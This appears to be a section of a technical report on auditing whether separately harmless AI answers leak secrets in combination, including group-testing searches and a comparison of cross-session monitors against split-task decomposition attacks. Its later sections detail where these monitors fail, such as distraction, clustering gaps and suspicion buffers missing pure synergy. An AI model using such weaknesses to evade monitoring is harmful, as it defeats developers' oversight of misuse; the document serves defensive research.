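Goodall and colleagues emphasise that all three reader models gave positive synergy, and more redundancy for real premises than for unrelated ones. But the sign of the interaction information depended on the model, so an auditor can't describe a pair of texts as synergistic without naming the model used. The researchers advise against comparing absolute values between models and recommend using one model throughout a study. An audit with several models should therefore rank the combinations separately for each model, and shouldn't reuse a warning threshold set for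 one model with another.

Some of the differences may come from miscalibration, meaning that a reader's probabilities don't match how often it is right. Suppose a reader gives 0.92 to its favourite venue and divides the rest equally among the other three, but its favourite is correct only 70% of the time. The average information is

0.7 × log₂(0.92/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.027/0.25) ≈ 0.35 bits.

If the reader had given its top guess a probability of 0.70, the average would have been 0.64 bits. The reader's guesses are equally accurate in both cases, but its overconfidence makes the estimate miss almost half of the leak.

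The auditor can fit a correction on a separate set of trials with planted secrets and apply it to the audit. A reader may be well calibrated given one answer but overconfident given three, which would distort the interaction, so the auditor should check calibration at each subset size. Goodall and colleagues note that miscalibration doesn't disappear with scale, so using a larger model isn't enough.

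### Information that a reader can use

Even a perfectly calibrated reader may be unable to combine the answers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain a lot of information, in the ordinary sense, about the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are almost useless to anyone who can't break the code.

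*Usable information* takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule f turns an answer A into probabilities for the target T, and H_V(T|A) is the lowest average surprise, −log₂ f[A](T), that any rule in V can achieve. H_V(T) is the lowest average surprise without the answer. The usable information is

I_V(A→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|A).

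If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can't be negative if the reader can always ignore the answer. A language model with a fixed way of reading its prompt may be unable to ignore it, which is one reason unrelated premises had negative scores when measured separately.

Processing a text can't increase its mutual information with a target, because the processing adds nothing about the target, but it can increase the usable information. Suppose one answer names Maya's venue in Welsh and another is a Welsh lesson. The first answer gives 2 bits of mutual information and the lesson gives none, so there is no synergy by this measure. But Maya, who doesn't know any Welsh, learns nothing from either text alone and 2 bits from both together. Usable information is more relevant to uplift, since some answers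 help by teaching a method rather than by stating anything about the target. An audit with a reader who already knows the method would miss this synergy, although it would find the leak in the joint information.

A reader that is too weak creates the opposite problem. If a model can't follow the bus route through three remarks, it will still give the rose garden a probability of 0.25, and the audit will miss the leak. A low score is therefore evidence only about readers no more capable than the one tested. The auditor can check the reader by giving it planted sets that need as many steps as the combinations in the audit. If it fails on those, its low scores in the audit are little evidence that the combinations are safe.

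Goodall and colleagues tested their software similarly, by training small networks on logic gates. They confirmed that the method found more than 0.8 bits of synergy for exclusive-or and almost none for copies. Riedl and Rosas include this kind of test in their reporting checklist. Such a test shows that the calculation works, but not that a particular reader can combine real answers.

An auditor should also let the reader reason in writing before it gives its probabilities, because the reasoning can help it use information that it couldn't use before. The reasoning will vary between runs, so the auditor needs several runs for each subset.

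### Counting answers and sampling bias

Another approach is to sort the answers into categories and count how often each category occurs with each value of the target. This doesn't require a reader, but the resulting estimate can show synergy that is due to chance.

Suppose an auditor runs 500 trials, sorting each of two answers into one of ten categories, and the target has four possible values. The answers are independent of each other and of the target, so the true information values are all zero. But there are 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 possible combinations, so each occurs only 1.25 times on average. Some pairs of categories will appear mostly with one target value by chance, which will make the estimated joint information greater than zero.

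The usual approximation for the average error in an estimate of mutual information from counts is

(m − 1)(k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits,

where m and k are the numbers of values the two variables can take and N is the number of trials. The pair of answers has m = 100, which gives 99 × 3/(1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.43 bits. Each single answer has m = 10, which gives about 0.04 bits. Whole-minus-sum is therefore about 0.43 − 0.08 = 0.35 bits, all of it false. The approximation is best for larger samples. If all the categories are equally likely, a direct calculation for 500 trials gives a false synergy of about 0.43 bits.

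With 5,000 trials, the error falls to about 0.035 bits, and reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 17,500 trials. Adding a third answer with ten categories makes the error much larger, because there are then 1,000 combinations of categories and most of those that occur in 500 trials occur only once. A combination that occurs only once seems to determine the venue perfectly, so the estimated joint information would be about 1.7 of the 2 possible bits even if the answers revealed nothing about the venue.

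Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied this bias in simulations and in recordings from the brains of mice, monkeys and humans. They found that it is much larger for synergy than for redundancy, grows with the number of categories, and shrinks as samples are added. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) reports that, in brain scans of eight people, correcting for the bias reduced the estimated joint information for one visual area from 242 bits to 115.

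A simple correction is to shuffle the targets among the trials, recalculate, and subtract the result, since any information left after shuffling must come from chance. But Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias is smaller when the answers carry more information, so shuffling may subtract too much from a real leak. Using fewer categories also reduces the bias. With three categories per answer instead of ten, the error in the example is only about 0.02 bits. However, a broad category may combine answers whose differences matter.

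A reader model with fixed settings avoids this bias because it isn't fitted to the audit's own trials. Training a classifier to act as the reader brings the bias back, so the auditor then has to measure the scores on trials left out of the training.

### Counting in studies of model reasoning

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses counts to find repetition in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The target is the final answer, and the two sources are the current step and all the steps before it. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates 3x, then 2y, and finally 3x + 2y. Neither of the first two steps determines the total by itself, but the two together do.

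One piece of reasoning is only one sample, so Halder and colleagues had another model write up to 50 variants of each problem, with different numbers but the same wording and steps. They then converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the embeddings into ten clusters. An auditor could generate variants of a conversation in the same way, with different planted secrets.

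On a set of problems with labelled redundant steps, the method classified steps with 61.9% accuracy, about 10 percentage points better than the stronger of two simpler methods. This is a modest result for redundancy, and the synergy estimates are harder to trust. In one problem, the task is to find how many hours a week someone runs, given the distance run each day, five days of running and a speed of 10 miles an hour. Only the distance varies, and the earlier steps state it, so those steps determine the answer and the true synergy is zero. But for one pair of sources, the estimated synergy was 0.12 bits with 10 clusters, 0.22 with 15 and 0.34 with 20.

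Sampling bias would produce an increase like this. Clustering may also contribute, because it blurs the distance, and two blurred texts can complement each other even when the originals don't. Halder and colleagues point out that the general pattern of the parts stayed the same as the number of clusters changed, which is enough for finding the largest part, as they set out to do, but not for an audit that has to test whether the synergy is above zero.

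### An audit of unlearning

Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget specific data, such as private records, without retraining it from scratch. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether this *unlearning* has worked. The target is one bit, whether a text belongs to the data the model was supposed to forget. The two sources are the internal activity of the original model and of the altered model as each processes that text. Information about the target that is available from both sources is *residual knowledge*, which the altered model has kept.

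To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and required the two classifiers to make matching predictions. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a benchmark of invented authors. Residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, a basic unlearning method that trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data, and 0.08 bits after RMU, which changes the model's internal representations. A model retrained without the unwanted data had 0.002 bits.

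The method gives a lower bound on redundancy, so a high value is a clear sign that information remains, while a low value could mean that the classifiers failed to find it. A lower bound is less useful for auditing synergy because, if the other terms are correct, underestimating redundancy makes synergy too low by the same amount. The method also needs access to the internals of both models, whereas an audit of answers needs only the texts.

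Goel and colleagues checked their residual knowledge scores against actual attacks. Audits of combined answers still lack this kind of evidence. Across three families of models and two ways of recovering the forgotten data, the scores' correlation with the attacks' success rate was between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. An auditor of answers could run a similar check with planted secrets. Answers from a model that never received the secret should score close to zero, and combinations with higher scores should help more people name the correct target.

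## Finding the combination among many answers

In the bus-route example, the auditor already had the right three answers. A real user may have 100 answers, most of them irrelevant, and the auditor doesn't know which to combine. They contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 trios and about 3.9 million sets of four. (Deciding which conversations to pool is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

Checking every trio is expensive. With every order of every trio and its subsets, one wording of one question takes 980,201 prompts.

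False alarms are a bigger problem. If a test wrongly flags one harmless trio in a thousand, checking every trio gives about 160 false alarms for a single user and 1.6 million for 10,000 users.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm for one user below 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*), which allows each trio a false alarm rate of about 3 in 10 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 3.1 to 5.0 standard errors, or from 0.31 to 0.50 bits for scores with a standard error of 0.1 bits. The auditor will then miss many real leaks between the two thresholds.

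The auditor could also measure the noise directly. Riedl and Rosas note that researchers often correct whole-minus-sum by comparing it with scores from shuffled data. The auditor would swap the targets among users, repeat the whole search, and record the highest score that chance produces. But each repetition would take almost a million more prompts.

Averaging over the combinations doesn't help either. Riedl and Rosas describe a common test that computes the synergy of every pair in a system and takes the median. That may be reasonable for a team of AI agents, but one leaking pair out of 4,950 would barely change the median.

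### Building up from single answers

Searching for combinations among only the ten most informative single answers is a shortcut that works reasonably well for accumulation but fails for pure synergy. In accumulation, each answer reveals something by itself. In the parity case, every incomplete subset reveals 0 bits, so the three remarks about the cake and the shops can't be distinguished from the 97 irrelevant answers until all three are together. Noise then determines which ten answers are kept, and the chance that they include all three remarks is about 1 in 1,350.

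Computer scientists study a similar problem called *learning parities with noise*. A learner sees many random strings of bits, each labeled odd or even according to the number of 1s in certain hidden positions. Some of the labels are wrong. The task is to find the positions. If all the labels were right, the learner could find them by solving a set of linear equations. But solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors build up. If one label in ten is wrong, the sum of two labels is wrong 18% of the time, as with the two noisy answers earlier.

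Cryptographers have long treated the general problem as hard enough to base encryption on. A computer can try all 161,700 ways to choose three hidden positions among 100, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten among 1,000.

An auditor with only a log of past trials, listing the contents of the answers and the target for each, would face this problem. But an auditor with a reader model can choose which answers to show it, whereas the learner has to take whatever strings arrive. The bank the party is on is a parity of what the three remarks say, but whether it leaks is a logical AND of which remarks the reader sees. The remarks leak nothing about the bank until all three are present, at which point they reveal it completely. An auditor can therefore find the combination by starting with all the answers and removing some.

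Some of the difficulty moves to the reader, who has to notice which of the 100 answers belong together. Ordinary language makes this easier, because the remarks mention the same cake and shops. Finding three pieces of one of Shamir's secrets among 100 unlabelled numbers would be much harder.

### Testing all the answers first

By the chain rule, adding answer B to answer A changes the joint information about T by I(T;B|A), which is never negative, so adding answers never reduces joint information. If 100 answers together reveal less than the auditor's threshold, so does every subset of them. Testing the full set once therefore clears all of its roughly 10³⁰ subsets.

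This also reduces the number of false alarms. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, testing 10,000 harmless users gives about 10 false alarms instead of 1.6 million. Each target needs its own test, so 50 targets would raise the number to about 500, but that is few enough for the auditor to repeat those 500 tests with fresh runs and another reader.

If the whole set of answers reveals too much, the auditor has to narrow it down to the harmful combination. The idea of testing many things at once comes from *group testing*. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a proposal to pool soldiers' blood samples when testing for syphilis. One infected sample makes a pool positive, so a tester can split a positive pool in half and test each half.

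Simple halving doesn't work for answers that leak only in combination. If the auditor splits 100 answers into two random halves, the three that leak together are split between the halves about 76% of the time, and then both halves test negative. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) discusses this variant of group testing, called *complex group testing*, in which a test is positive only if it contains a whole positive subset.

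The solution is to keep each answer once the search shows it is needed. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) uses a divide-and-conquer search of this type to explain why a customer's requirements for a product conflict. Rodler (2020) describes the search's later use in fault diagnosis, recommender systems and software verification. For any *monotone* property, meaning one that a set keeps when it grows, the search finds an irreducible subset, which loses the property if any member is removed. "Reveals at least 1.5 bits" is such a property if adding an answer never reduces the joint information. Programmers use a related method, delta debugging, to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part responsible.

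A simple version for an audit goes as follows:

1. Put the answers in order and test the whole set. Stop if it is below the threshold.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the list that reaches the threshold, by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The last answer in that stretch is needed, so keep it.
3. Test the kept answers alone. If they reach the threshold, the search is over.
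4. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with only the answers that come before the one just found, and show the kept answers in every test.

Suppose Maya has 100 answers, and the three remarks about the bus route are numbers 12, 47 and 81. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, the search takes 22 tests.

| Answers always shown | Other answers shown, and whether the set reaches 1.5 bits | Found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–100 yes, 1–50 no, 1–75 no, 1–87 yes, 1–81 yes, 1–78 no, 1–79 no, 1–80 no | 81 |
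| 81 | None no, 1–40 no, 1–60 yes, 1–50 yes, 1–45 no, 1–47 yes, 1–46 no | 47 |
| 47, 81 | None no, 1–23 yes, 1–11 no, 1–17 yes, 1–14 yes, 1–12 yes | 12 |
| 12, 47, 81 | None yes | |

This search takes at most 25 tests to find a harmful combination of three answers among 100. It can't be much faster, because a yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one trio out of 161,700 takes at least 18 tests. Each further answer in the combination adds up to eight tests, so a leak made up of 30 weak clues could take about 240.

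Sorting the answers by time helps because the first answer found, number 81, is then the one that completed the leak. Refusing it would have kept Maya below the threshold up to that point.

The search finds one irreducible subset, but there may be others. Any other must lack at least one of the three answers found, since a larger subset containing all three would be reducible. The auditor can therefore test the 99 answers without number 12, the 99 without 47, and the 99 without 81. If all three tests are negative, there are no other irreducible subsets. If any test is positive, the auditor repeats the search on those 99 answers. The number of tests can grow quickly if many combinations overlap.

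A single wrong result can send the search in the wrong direction. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 22 are right is about 32%. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises that chance to about 97% if the errors are independent. They won't be if the reader consistently misreads a particular remark, so the auditor should confirm the final subset with fresh runs and a different reader.

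This search doesn't use interaction information, so it also finds leaks that arise by plain accumulation. Once the auditor has detected a leak using joint information, they can show the reader all eight subsets of the trio and calculate whole-minus-best-pair and the other scores to learn whether the answers mattered only in combination. Testing eight subsets takes little work, and the auditor no longer has to worry about 161,700 chances of a false alarm.

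### When extra answers distract the reader

The search depends on joint information never falling as answers are added. For a perfect reader, this is true of mutual information, which measures what the reader learns on average. In a single case, a true answer can make even a perfect reader less confident of the truth, as with the guess about where the rowing club meets. This matters mostly for weak leaks, because a perfect reader who has already proved where the party is will stay certain after seeing more true answers.

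Real readers can also be distracted by text that should make no difference. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. The analysis traced the errors to the combination of "trolley" (used twice), "pulling" and "lever", which the model probably associated with the original puzzle. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors.

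This evidence comes from one puzzle and a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a current reader would lose track of three relevant answers among 100. The auditor needs to measure this, because if distraction makes the whole set score below the threshold, the search stops at the first test and reports that the user's answers are safe.

The other answers are distracting the reader if a subset scores clearly higher than a larger set that contains it. If the bus-route trio gives 1.88 bits and all 100 answers give 1.6, the other 97 have lowered the reader's score by 0.28 bits. The auditor can't make this comparison before finding the trio, so they should take a trio already known to leak, mix it with 7, 27 and then 97 of the user's other answers, and see at what point the reader stops finding it.

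If the reader fails with 100 answers but can handle 60, the auditor can divide the answers into five blocks of 20 and test all ten unions of three blocks. Any three answers fall within at least one union. If the reader can handle only 30 answers, ten blocks of 10 give 120 unions. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, those 120 tests would wrongly flag about 11% of harmless users, which is still far better than the 160 false alarms per user from testing every trio separately. The unions cover every trio, but they could miss a leak that needs four or more answers, because those answers could be spread over more than three blocks.

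The auditor can also let the reader note which answers seem connected, then retest it with only those answers. A person trying to learn the venue would ignore the useless answers, so the most relevant figure for a set is the score of its best subset. The auditor should then measure that subset again in fresh runs, as with the best order.

### Recovering several interactions at once

An auditor may want to find all the strong interactions in a set of answers, not just one leaking subset at a time. Researchers who explain the behaviour of language models have developed methods for this. The researchers hide different parts of a prompt, record how the model's output changes, and work out which parts affect it in combination.

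These methods are closely related to interaction information. Any score that depends on which answers are present can be written as a sum of AND terms, each contributing only when all its answers are present. If the score is joint information, the term for two or more answers is their interaction information. Finding the large terms therefore finds the large interactions, but their sign still doesn't distinguish redundant answers from answers that are informative only together, because three copies of one answer have a term of +1, the same as parity.

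100 answers have 2¹⁰⁰ possible terms. The methods assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few terms are large. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues examined three models with about 20 inputs each and found that a few thousand of the roughly one million terms could reproduce the output almost perfectly. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports a check that supports sparsity in language models.

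If the scores are exact, an auditor can use the method in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It repeatedly splits the possible terms into groups and drops any group whose total is zero. The number of tests needed to find s terms, each involving up to d of n answers, grows in proportion to s × d × log(n/d). The method requires that large terms in the same group not cancel out, but in an audit they often will. If two answers both reveal that the party is outdoors, each has a term of +1 and the pair has a term of −1, so a group containing one answer's term and the pair's term adds up to zero. The auditor would have to remove paraphrases first. Erginbas and colleagues leave noisy scores as an open question.

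SPEX can handle noise. It writes the score as a sum of parity terms, which rise or fall depending on whether an odd or even number of their inputs are present. This avoids a problem with AND terms, which overlap and can therefore amplify small errors. The auditor can convert the parity terms into AND terms afterwards.

Each SPEX measurement mixes many terms. To separate them, SPEX switches chosen groups of inputs between hidden and shown. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its inputs, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the inputs. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the inputs when a few signs are wrong.

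Kang and colleagues report that SPEX works with about 1,000 inputs. In an example much like the audit's problem, a question depended on three sentences out of 128, and SPEX identified those three as the strongest of 341,376 possible three-way interactions. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotators marked only which text was relevant, not how it combined, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Agreement with the annotators is therefore better evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences than that it describes their interaction correctly.

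SPEX also needs many model calls. Finding interactions of up to five among 100 inputs takes about 20,000, although that is far fewer than the 75 million possible sets of five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many calls. It hides random parts of the input and trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from what remains. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes no further calls to the model.

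The trees work well because interactions in language models tend to be *hierarchical*, meaning that if a set of inputs has a large term, its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues removed one input at a time from each of the largest terms. More than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the largest terms.

This pattern holds even for pure synergy, where the smaller subsets reveal nothing. The pattern concerns parity terms, and an AND of three answers spreads equally over all eight parity terms that those answers can form. Suppose the auditor tests 200 random halves of the 100 answers. About one in eight will contain the whole bus-route trio and leak. About a quarter of the halves that include answer 12 will leak, and none of the others will. For an irrelevant answer, the rate is about one in eight whether or not the half includes it. So answer 12 stands out clearly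 when the auditor removes it from larger sets, even though it reveals nothing when shown alone.

Butler and colleagues found that the trees perform worse on an artificial function that has large terms for sets of five inputs but none for their subsets. That function rises and falls as inputs are added. For a perfect reader, joint information never falls as answers are added, so this weakness should matter less in an audit unless the reader is badly distracted.

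Repetition is a more likely problem. If ten answers all reveal that the party is outdoors, 99.9% of random halves contain at least one of them, so hiding any one has almost no effect. Large combinations are also difficult. If a leak needs ten answers, only about one random half in a thousand contains them all. The search that starts with the whole set can handle both cases, and would find the ten answers needed for the leak in at most 81 tests.

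Sets labeled synergistic also need checking. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to find training images that worked together to influence an image classifier. They acknowledge that their rule for identifying synergy is a heuristic, and one set it selected contained redundant pictures of birds.

The whole-first search is probably better for most audits because it needs about 25 tests, while ProxySPEX needs perhaps 2,000. ProxySPEX is more useful when a user's answers contain many overlapping combinations. It is also more useful when speed matters more than the number of tests, because its tests are independent and can all run at once.

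## Comparison with monitors that read across conversations

The search for a harmful combination starts with one person's answers already collected. A developer monitoring real traffic must first decide which conversations to group together. Since 2025, several research groups have built monitors to catch people who split a harmful task across conversations. These monitors differ mainly in how they select what to read.

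None of these monitors calculates interaction information. Most assess what a person asked, whereas the audit measures what a reader could learn from the answers. A suspicious question with a useless answer counts against the user in most of these monitors but adds nothing to the audit's score.

### Selecting by suspicion

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that scores each prompt separately with a safety classifier and keeps a buffer of up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history. A language model then reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or benign.

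Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier made by Meta, scored 0.60 on single prompts from split tasks. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76, and adding the buffer raised it to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger model that was better at combining the extra context, gained much more from the buffer, rising from 0.71 to 0.86.

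The share of harmful users that the monitor catches depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts, so an AUC of 0.86 doesn't mean that it catches 86%. Brown and colleagues found that false alarms rose sharply when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to many accounts. Its monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and an embedding, then compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close. A second language model reads the most suspicious entries of a cluster together, but only if the new request scores highly or the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious entries. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than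 comparing it with every earlier request, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The test hid 50 split cybersecurity exercises in ordinary coding and web traffic. With ten times as much benign traffic as harmful traffic, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 times as much benign traffic, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the other monitor caught 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

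Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The figures above don't show this directly because the two tests used different false-alarm rates. The trend matters more than either result because real traffic probably contains far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed detection, and that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore compares each request with several clusters. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), because people reused variants of the same one across accounts.

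### Selecting by purpose

Two requests can serve the same project without resembling each other. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding places these questions far apart because they have different subjects.

Liao and colleagues also define the danger formally. Suppose a person asks k allowed questions and receives the answers x₁ to x_k. A *composer* C, which could be a person or another model, combines them into one output. If F is the set of forbidden outputs, the *compositional safety risk* is

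E[P(C(x₁, …, x_k) ∈ F)],

the probability that the combined output is forbidden, averaged over the sets of questions a person might ask. If the forbidden output is the venue of Maya's party, her first three answers give a risk of 1, and the two cake remarks alone give one half, because she has to guess between two venues.

Like joint information, this measures the total, so an auditor who wants to know whether the combination was necessary also has to calculate the risk for the smaller subsets.

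The paper's main theorem bounds the difference between a model's risk and the risk from an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in the training data. The difference is at most √(½ΣΔᵢ), where Δᵢ is the model's excess loss on question i, or how much worse it predicts the ideal answers than the ideal model does. As a model improves, its risk therefore approaches the risk in its training data, which may be higher or lower than the model's earlier risk.

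In practice the bound is loose. Excess loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and adds up over every token of every answer. Once the total reaches 2 nats, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. Five answers of 300 tokens each would have to average less than about 0.0013 nats of excess loss per token to keep the total below 2 nats.

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model, as a defence, to place questions from the same task close together. When a new question arrives, this *retriever* finds the closest earlier questions, and a language model judges the group. The retriever's ten closest matches to a reworded question included 65% of the other questions from its task, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose embedding model, which was more than 25 times as large. Given five retrieved questions, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 77% of harmful tasks, and it was correct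 in 91% of the cases it judged harmful.

Adding unrelated questions reduced accuracy only slightly. Among 50,000 real user questions, the closest match came from the right task about 96% of the time. When the researchers added similar questions from other tasks, that share fell to 77%. After they also added more competing tasks, the five retrievers they tested ranked the right task first for only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful tasks, compared with 88% to 96% of questions from benign tasks.

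*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea without a language model as judge or any user identities. It stores two embeddings of every request. The first represents the request's wording, and if a new request closely matches an old one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the second embedding, which is trained to place requests with similar harmful purposes close together, with those of all earlier requests, and blocks the new request if it finds even one close match.

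TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In one test, its first block came on average at the 2.65th request, when the person already had one or two answers, which could be too late for a leak that needs only two answers. TwinGate performed far worse when Sun and colleagues replaced its specially trained embedding with a general one from a much larger model, so similarity of meaning isn't enough to find the pieces of one task.

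### Counting components

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks which components of harmful projects a user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of project needs. A language model then reads the assistant's messages in each session and marks which components they supply. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts once however many sessions repeat it. It flags the user when the components obtained cover a chosen share of any listed project.

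Isak and Dressman compared this monitor with two others on 336 test cases, using the same language model as judge for all three. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, *recall* is the share of attacks caught, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
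| The 20 messages most similar to known harms | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reading across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the second monitor is only 3 points of recall, or about five cases if half of the 336 were attacks. Its advantage is clearer with repetitive histories. When the test histories contained 25 copies of one session, the second monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies filled its 20 places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

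The tests covered only two kinds of harmful project. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can detect a project only if an expert has already divided it into components. An auditor has the same problem with harms that nobody has listed.

### Reading everything

The simplest monitor rereads the whole conversation each time a request arrives. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) reports that a small, carefully prompted model of this kind stopped 93% of split tasks, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The paper calls defending against such tasks "surprisingly easy".

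That result is for split tasks whose parts all appear in one conversation, which makes them much easier to recognise. Sun and colleagues tested a similar monitor, which read a fixed number of recent requests, on anonymous traffic from many users. It caught a fairly high share of attacks but wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign requests.

Even a monitor that reads across conversations can miss attacks in a long record. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26 attacks and 28 benign cases. The model read each session separately, the full log of all sessions, or a buffer of 50 messages chosen largely for how surprising they were. In the harder version of the test, another model had rewritten sessions that looked suspicious on their own. The last column covers the 14 benign cases that Azarafrooz designed to resemble attacks.

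| What the model read | Attacks caught | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms on difficult benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

All the logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so the full-log reader had every message and still did worse than the reader with a 50-message buffer. This is the distraction problem that could also stop a whole-first search at its first test. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference. In the harder version, the buffer reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that it caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

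One of the 26 attacks, the "mosaic" case, resembles Maya's party. Someone asks a series of legitimate questions about an organisation, and only the collected answers are harmful. The full-log reader missed both versions of this attack, and the buffer caught both. But the reader that saw one session at a time also flagged both, so at least one session looked suspicious by itself and the case isn't pure synergy.

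### Which monitors would notice pure synergy

Suppose a monitor is instructed to stop the assistant from revealing the venue, and Maya gets the two cake remarks in separate conversations. The remarks are a case of pure synergy.

| Monitor | What it stores | Would it notice the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user buffer | Up to 30 prompts for each user | Only if each prompt looks somewhat suspicious |
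| Online clustering | Clusters of requests from all accounts, with suspicion scores | It would probably group the pair, but the judge reads the group only if the scores are high enough |
| Retrieval and classification | Earlier questions from all conversations | Yes, if the retriever connects the two questions and the judge sees how they combine |
| TwinGate | Two embeddings of each request, with no user identity | It may block the second request, but without checking what the answers reveal |
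| Magnet | A list of components for each user | Yes, if an expert has listed both facts as components |
| Sequential monitor | The current conversation | No, because the remarks are in different conversations |
| Full-log reader | Every message | Yes in principle, if other messages don't distract it |

A monitor that selects items by suspicion needs at least a weak signal in each one. Suppose a leak requires all three remarks about the cake and the shops, and a user's history has 100 prompts. If those three prompts look no more suspicious than the rest, a buffer of 30 prompts has about a one in 40 chance of containing all three. With 400 prompts in the history, the chance falls to about one in 2,600.

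A weak signal makes a large difference. If the classifier has an AUC of 0.76 for single prompts and its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the buffer will hold all three about 32% of the time with 100 prompts and 4% with 400.

However, a text can look suspicious without being informative. The answer to "Which side of the river is the cake shop on?" tells Maya nothing about the venue, but a classifier might still flag the question because she keeps asking about a party she isn't supposed to know about. So a monitor might still catch an item with an information score of zero, though not by checking what that answer reveals about the target.

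Monitors that group by purpose or count components don't need each piece to be suspicious, but they can also flag pieces that don't fit together. For example, if one remark is about Maya's cake and the other is about a neighbour's, the topic and components are the same as if both were about Maya's, but the pair reveals nothing. A joint information score would distinguish the two cases.

Counting components can give an earlier warning than measuring information. Two of Shamir's three pieces reveal 0 bits, so an audit would report no leak until the third arrives, but Magnet would already have counted two of the three components.

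### Whether real misuse is synergy or accumulation

Nobody seems to have measured how much real misuse depends on synergy. Liao and colleagues point out that their experiments don't even show how common split tasks are, because estimating that would require developers' private logs. Public reports of misuse describe what people asked for, but not how much each answer revealed on its own and in combination with the others.

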